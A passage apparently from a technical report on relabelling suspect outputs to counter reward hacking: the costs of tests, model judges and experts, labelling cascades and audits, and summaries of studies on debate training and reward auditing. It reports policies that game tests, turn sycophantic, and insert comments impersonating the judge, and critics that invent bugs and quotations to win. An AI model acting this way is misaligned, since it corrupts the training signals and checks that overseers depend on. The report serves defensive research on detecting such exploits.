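Prices for training environments, the simulated settings where a policy attempts tasks, show how large the fixed cost can be. They overstate F because the environments include more than tests. According to SemiAnalysis, a simulated website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Laboratories buy each site once and reuse it for later models. A $20,000 site costs $20 per verdict after 1,000 attempts and 2 cents after a million.

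Developers also pay for the computing that the policy uses on each task. If a policy attempts a task 320 times at $1.50 per attempt, the computing costs $480. Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in expensive tasks, expected the computing cost per task to rise about fivefold within a year, to a few thousand dollars. It argues that cheap tasks are a false economy because they waste this computing. In a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year.

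Relabelling spreads the fixed cost over fewer labels, because each refresh round needs different tests. Suppose new tests for one programming problem cost $100 to write and audit, and a refresh round contains 20 suspect programs for that problem. Each label then costs $5, about as much as a label from one of Wen and colleagues' code raters. Developers can recover some of the cost by later using the tests in the ordinary training reward.

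Audits can cost more than the tests themselves. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. If each review took an hour at $50, the audit would have cost about $41,000, or $300 a task. A developer who skips an audit saves money but risks labelling correct programs as wrong.

Writing tests against a particular program also has a substantial marginal cost, because an agent like Shi and colleagues' has to study each suspect program separately. If it wrote 100,000 tokens per program at the Grok 4 price, each attempt to break a program would cost $1.50, whether or not it succeeded.

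### Cost per caught exploit

Suppose developers send n suspect outputs to a relabeller that charges c per label. A share π of the suspects is bad, and the relabeller accepts a share f of these. The labels cost nc and catch nπ(1 − f) exploits, so:

cost per caught exploit = c / (π(1 − f))

If 80% of the suspect outputs are exploits, a rater who charges $5 per output and accepts 47.9% of exploits costs $5 / (0.8 × 0.521), or about $12, per exploit caught. At the same exploit rate, a model judge that costs $0.004 per output and accepts 54% of exploits costs about $0.011 per exploit caught.

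This example illustrates the formula but can't be used to rank the two relabellers, because the numbers come from different tasks. The rater's error rate comes from checking programs. The judge's price is the price of using Claude Opus 4.7 to match answers to a reference. Its error rate comes from Wang's experiment, in which a much smaller judge checked mathematics without a reference and the policy had trained directly against that judge.

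The cost per caught exploit depends heavily on the share of suspect outputs that are exploits. If only 5% were, the rater would cost about $192 per caught exploit instead of $12, and the judge about 17 cents instead of 1. Selecting suspects carefully therefore saves much more money when labels are expensive.

Measuring f also costs money. To estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, developers need reliable labels for about 380 exploits. If 80% of suspected exploits are real, they have to check about 480 outputs to find that many. A 50-minute review at $50 an hour costs about $42, so the measurement costs about $20,000. Developers also have to repeat it as the policy changes, so a judge can be expensive to use responsibly even if each label costs a fraction of a cent.

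### Harm from missed exploits and false rejections

The cheapest relabeller nearly always has the lowest cost per caught exploit. The judge in the example would still have the lower cost, $5 per catch, if it accepted 99.9% of exploits. But among 1,000 suspect outputs containing 800 exploits, it would then catch about one and confirm the other 799 exploits as good.

At the original error rates, the rater would catch about 417 of the 800 exploits for $5,000, and the judge about 368 for $4. Using the rater therefore costs about $100 more for each of the 49 additional exploits caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those exploits would do if they entered the training data labeled as good examples.

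The formula also leaves out false rejections. A program that rejected every output would catch all the exploits at almost no cost, but its labels would be useless for training.

### More labels from the same relabeller

Repeated labels help when a relabeller's mistakes are random. If a rater who charges $5 a label flips 10% of preference labels at random, developers need about 1.6 times as many labels on nearly even pairs as they would if the rater made no mistakes, so a perfectly reliable label would be worth about $7.80. The judge, at $0.004 a label, would still cost less for the same information until it flipped nearly 49% of labels at random.

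Repeated verdicts don't help to catch exploits that a relabeller consistently accepts. If a judge always accepts a certain phrase, a hundred verdicts from it cost a hundred times as much as one and catch no more of the outputs that use the phrase. Rerunning the tests that supplied the training reward doesn't help either, because f is then 100%.

Lee and colleagues found that averaging a judge's verdicts over several explanations could make its labels worse. With 16 sampled explanations instead of one, agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. At their GPT-4 price, the cost would have risen from about $0.06 to $0.91 per pair. The single explanation used the judge's most likely wording at each step, and they suspect that the more random sampling used for the 16 lowered the quality of the reasoning.

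Other judges can also make the same mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines false rejections of answers to factual questions. Of the right answers that any one judge rejected, 61–88% were also rejected by most of the other judges, compared with 16–36% of the right answers it accepted. A majority vote among these judges would cost several times as much as one verdict and keep most of the false rejections.

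In one pairing, making the judge stricter reduced the trained model's wrong answers from 31% to 2%, but the model also refused to answer more questions. A relabeller that catches more exploits by rejecting anything doubtful can have a similar effect on the policy.

### Delay to the training run

Human labels take time. If 1,000 outputs each need a 50-minute review, 50 raters working six hours a day will finish in about 2.8 days. Judge models can label many outputs at once and could finish the same batch much sooner.

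If the training run stops in the meantime, the delay adds to the price of every label:

added cost per label = hours of delay × value of an hour of training / number of labels

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices active training of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, at $100 an hour. If an idle hour costs that much, the 67-hour delay adds about $6.70 to each label. For a larger run that costs $10,000 an hour, the delay adds $670 to each label, far more than the $42 review.

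Developers can keep training while they wait for corrected labels, but the policy will have changed by the time the labels arrive, as happens on InternLM2's slow path. A faster relabeller also does not shorten reward model retraining, which Lee and colleagues describe as time-consuming.

### When a dearer label is worth buying

A developer can compare relabellers by adding the harm from their mistakes to their price. Let H be the harm from confirming one exploit as good, b the false rejection rate and G the harm from rejecting one good output. The expected cost per suspect is:

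c + πfH + (1 − π)bG

If two relabellers reject equally many good outputs, the dearer one is worth buying when:

H > (c₂ − c₁) / (π(f₁ − f₂))

Subscript 1 refers to the cheaper relabeller and 2 to the more expensive one. Suppose a judge costs $0.004 per label and accepts 60% of exploits, while an expert costs $42 and accepts 20%. If 80% of the suspect outputs are exploits, the expert is worth paying for when the harm from a missed exploit, H, exceeds about $131. If only 5% are exploits, the threshold is about $2,100. If both relabellers accept the same exploits, no value of H justifies the higher price.

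H is hard to estimate for a single output because the damage depends on what the reward model learns from the whole batch. It may be easier to consider the chance that a refresh round fails. Expert labels for 1,000 suspects cost about $42,000 more than the judge's. If a failed round wastes 100 hours of training at $10,000 an hour, the expert labels recover their extra cost if they reduce the chance of failure by at least 4.2 percentage points. If training costs $100 an hour, a failed round wastes only $10,000, so saved training time alone can't justify the extra cost. Preventing harm to users could still justify it if the exploit might reach a released model.

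Better labels are most valuable when they reverse the reward model's preference for an exploit. This happens if the rate at which the relabeller prefers the exploit to a sound response falls from 60% to 40%. A further fall to 20% only strengthens the correct preference, and developers might do that more cheaply with other training data.

Paying for more of a rater's time can also improve a label, as can paying a higher hourly rate. Three minutes with a $250-an-hour expert costs $12.50, the same as 15 minutes with a $50-an-hour rater. For a question about a long story, the extra time is probably more useful, because the rater can read the whole passage. The reference answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from people who had no time limit. For a bug that depends on an unfamiliar programming library, the expert's knowledge may be more useful than the extra 12 minutes.

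## Combining the three relabellers

An expert who needs 50 minutes per output can't check thousands of them, but cheaper relabellers can settle most cases first. Developers can arrange the relabellers in a cascade, where an output moves to a more expensive stage only if the cheaper ones leave its label in doubt. The main danger is that an exploit that fools every cheap stage never reaches the expert.

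### From tests to experts

The developers start with execution checks wherever they have tests or reference answers that played no part in the training reward. They label an output bad if it fails. They don't yet label the others good, because incorrect programs can pass tests with poor coverage, and few tests check the policy's messages to the user.

Judge models then assess everything that passed and the outputs that have no check. Two judges from different model families are more useful than one, because disagreement between them suggests the label is doubtful. The old reward model can't be one of them, because it scored every suspect output highly.

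Experts label the outputs that the judges disagree on and a random sample of those that the judges agree on. The table uses a hypothetical batch of 4,000 suspect programs, half of them exploits.

| Result | Exploits | Good programs | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the held-out tests | 1,500 | 100 | Label bad |
| Passes, but both judges reject it | 250 | 40 | Label bad |
| Passes, and the judges disagree | 150 | 260 | Send to an expert |
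| Passes, and both judges accept it | 100 | 1,600 | Label good, after an audit |

If the experts make no mistakes, the cascade catches 1,900 of the 2,000 exploits and wrongly rejects 140 good programs. Having the experts review 410 disputed programs at $42 each costs about $17,000, compared with $168,000 for the whole batch.

Each judge in this example accepts 35% of the 500 exploits that pass the tests. If the judges' errors were independent, about 61 exploits would be accepted by both. Shared errors raise that number to 100.

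### Auditing the agreements

Those 100 exploits passed the tests, and both judges accepted them. Experts who reviewed only disagreements would never see them, and a third judge would expose only the ones it rejected. Random sampling can find them because it selects outputs regardless of whether any model has flagged them.

Suppose the experts check 200 of the 1,700 accepted programs and find that 12 are exploits, for an estimated share of 6%. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%, so the accepted programs probably include about 50 to 170 exploits. The developers would need about four times as many expert labels to halve the width of that interval.

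Even if the experts found no bad programs among the 200, the true share could still be about 1.5% (3 divided by the sample size), or 25 exploits. A trick that appears in 0.5% of accepted outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, and the policy may use it much more after the next refresh round.

The bad outputs that an audit finds can help developers find others. If nine of the 12 use the same trick, the developers can search the 1,500 unchecked programs for it and expect to find about 68 more. They then need a new random sample to estimate how many exploits remain.

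The estimate also depends on how many bad outputs the experts miss. If they miss a fifth, the sample contained about 15, or 7.5%, rather than the 12 they found. This correction requires a reliable estimate of the share they miss, which is hard to get if they overlook the same faults as the judges. The experts should therefore have more time, better tools or more information than the earlier stages had, and should decide on each output before they see the judges' verdict.

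Human raters also need to check a sample of the programs that both the tests and the judges reject. In the example, there are 1,890 of these programs, and 7% of them are good. If many of the good ones failed the same test, that test is probably faulty, and the developers can fix it and run it again.

### Directing human labels to doubtful pairs

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) chose what people should label by looking for pairs on which a reward model disagreed with its own training labels, rather than pairs on which judges disagreed. They had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model favoured the response that GPT-4o had chosen.

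Near the top of the ranking, the reward model's scores agreed with GPT-4o's labels, which were mostly right. Near the bottom, the reward model scored the two responses about equally or scored the other one higher, often because GPT-4o had mislabelled the pair. The researchers automatically flipped the labels at the very bottom and had people label the pairs just above them. They then retrained the reward model on the high-confidence pairs and the human-labelled ones, and ranked everything again. They repeated the human-labelled pairs in the training data so that the far more numerous model labels didn't outweigh them.

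On a set of comparisons between assistants' replies, RLTHF raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the data. On a set of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labelled 7%. Each human label raised accuracy about 16 times as much under RLTHF as it did on randomly chosen pairs in the first dataset, and about five times as much in the second. Without any human labels, five rounds on the first dataset raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

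Xu and colleagues tested their method only on ordinary pairs. On pairs that contain an exploit, it could fail in the same way as RIME, the label filter tested on simulated robots. If the reward model has learned the judge's preference for an exploit, its predictions will confidently match the wrong labels, so people never review them. Automatic flipping might also reverse some of the correct labels.

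RLTHF checks some confident labels, but the check covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch a gross misunderstanding of the task. In a batch of 10,000 pairs, that is fewer than ten labels. If 6% of the confident labels were wrong, even a sample of ten would contain no mistakes 54% of the time.

### Human labels as examples for the judges

Human labels can also improve a judge's verdicts on other outputs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used them this way in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to clean 40 million public comparisons, and kept 26 million for training reward models.

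In the first stage, trained annotators labelled a small share of the pairs. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human labels. For each pair where the reward model chose the wrong response, they retrieved eight similar unlabelled pairs. Where it gave the right response a probability p above one half, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.

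A group of language models labelled the new pairs after reading up to eight similar ones that people had already labelled. The researchers ran this cycle eight times. In a separate test, they compared the labels from several methods with their verified human labels.

| Labelling method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
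| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

The comparison somewhat favours the combined methods, because the reference labels and the retrieved examples came from the same annotators, who had access to language models. The 93% therefore measures how well the models reproduced the annotators' decisions, which may include mistakes.

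Human labelling helped more when annotators had detailed guidelines and outside tools. In one round, it raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points with these aids, but by only 0.4 points when annotators saw just the conversation and the two responses. After eight rounds, the average score was 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 when models did all the labelling.

The second stage used two reward models, one trained only on human-verified pairs, to determine which of the remaining labels to keep and which to reverse, without human labour. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then had people check random samples of both groups, who agreed with 92% of the reversed labels and 86% of the kept ones. They therefore disputed 14% of the kept labels, on which the original source and both reward models had agreed. Some of these disputes may be matters of taste, but a review of only the labels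 on which the source and models disagreed would have missed all of them.

These were ordinary pairs. The study's closest approximation to exploited outputs is a benchmark in which the worse response sometimes has the more attractive style. In those cases, the main 8-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for an earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

The researchers also trained policies against their reward models. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 40.9 after training against the new 8-billion-parameter reward model. Training against the team's previous reward model of that size lowered the average to 31.6. That fall could be a sign of reward hacking, but the researchers didn't measure hacking directly.

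The search for similar pairs may be the most useful part for relabelling. Once an expert has corrected one exploited output, developers could use the search to find others like it and show the judge the correction as an example. Someone still has to find the first exploited output, perhaps through a random audit.

### Experts with a model critic

Model critics can help the experts at the end of the cascade, though they also introduce errors. McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors a critic's draft review that they could edit. These contractors often deleted some of the critic's comments but less often added new ones.

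On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer reviews found more of the real bugs and contained more invented ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate reviews for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + length weight × number of passages criticised

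A higher length weight favours reviews that criticise more passages. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. Their reviews were also more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors.

An invented bug can lead an expert to reject a correct output. The critic may even have an incentive to invent plausible bugs, because it is trained against a reward model that predicts contractors' ratings. Developers can ask for an input that makes the program fail, as they can with bugs that raters report.

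McAleese and colleagues did not test outputs that a policy had optimised to fool anyone. Their naturally occurring bugs came from answers that a rater had already marked down, so the set excludes bugs that people usually miss. The inserted bugs were harder to catch because the contractors chose ones that a critic sometimes overlooked.

Using the same model as critic and judge also weakens an audit, because both can miss the same error and the expert may take the lack of criticism as reassurance.

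### Training the critic alongside the policy

A fixed critic may become less useful as the policy changes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic and a policy together on competition-style mathematics problems. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles, solving each problem as the generator and arguing that the solution was wrong as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

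The researchers compared this with ordinary training against the same judge, without a critic. Accuracy on separate problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

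With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones changed little. A policy rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A relabeller that relied on such a critic would reject nearly everything. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers expect critics to fool judges unless developers restrict the critics in some way.

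One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it only for defeating them, and it learned the same adversarial behaviour as a critic without that instruction. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations and errors. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable and improved the policy's accuracy.

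In preliminary tests, critics that were not trained alongside the policy did no better than having no critic, which suggests that adding a ready-made critic to a cascade may help little against a heavily optimised policy. Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic using correct answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. A developer who has correct answers for some problems might therefore get better labels from the trained critic's own verdict than from a weaker judge given its arguments.

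Unlike the other studies of combined methods above, this one tested outputs that training had selected for fooling the judge. But it covered only mathematics and used no human raters. The judge also supplied the reward directly, so nobody has tested whether debate would protect a reward model trained on the judge's labels.

### Finding suspects inside the reward model

A cascade can correct only the outputs that developers put into it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called the Hacker to get high scores from a fixed reward model. They also trained a small network called the Auditor to detect the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. The Hacker also received a higher reward if the Auditor classified its output as genuine,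 so each had to adapt to the other.

The Auditor needed examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring outputs might have been good. To choose examples, the researchers compared each output with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the Hacker's output's score minus the preferred response's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. If the preferred response scores 3, the rejected response 1 and the Hacker's output 5, G is 1. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's output, in the model's activations, matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. It is 1 when the directions match. If C is 0.2 in this example, the suspicion score is 0.8.

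The researchers tested the Auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploited responses, all with high reward. The reward model barely separated the two groups, with average scores of 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploited ones. Given the text, GPT-4 scored them 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor scored them 0.89 and 0.21.

In another analysis, the Auditor misclassified fewer than 9% of genuine responses and fewer than 9% of exploits. These error rates may be optimistic. Elsewhere, the chance that it rated a random genuine response above a random exploit was 79–84%, depending on the task. Error rates below 9% in both groups would put that chance at 82% or higher, so the results below 82% can't come from the same outputs as those error rates.

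Beigi and colleagues used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspected exploits, without relabelling them. They also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's outputs and then trained a new policy against it, which is close to a single refresh round. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
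|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model once removed about 73% of the increase in sycophancy but only 46% of the increase in test gaming. The Auditor did better on all three measures, but it assessed every output throughout training. Retraining the reward model several times might narrow the difference. GPT-4 classified which programs had gamed the tests, so the test-gaming figures could omit exploits that a judge model doesn't detect.

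Developers could combine the two methods by having the Auditor select suspect outputs and the cascade label them. They would still need to sample high-scoring outputs that the Auditor had passed, because it can miss unfamiliar exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy recognised excessive length fairly well, but Auditors trained on either sycophancy or excessive length did little better than guessing on test gaming. Developers would probably also have to retrain the Auditor after each refresh round, since retraining the reward model changes the activations the Auditor uses.
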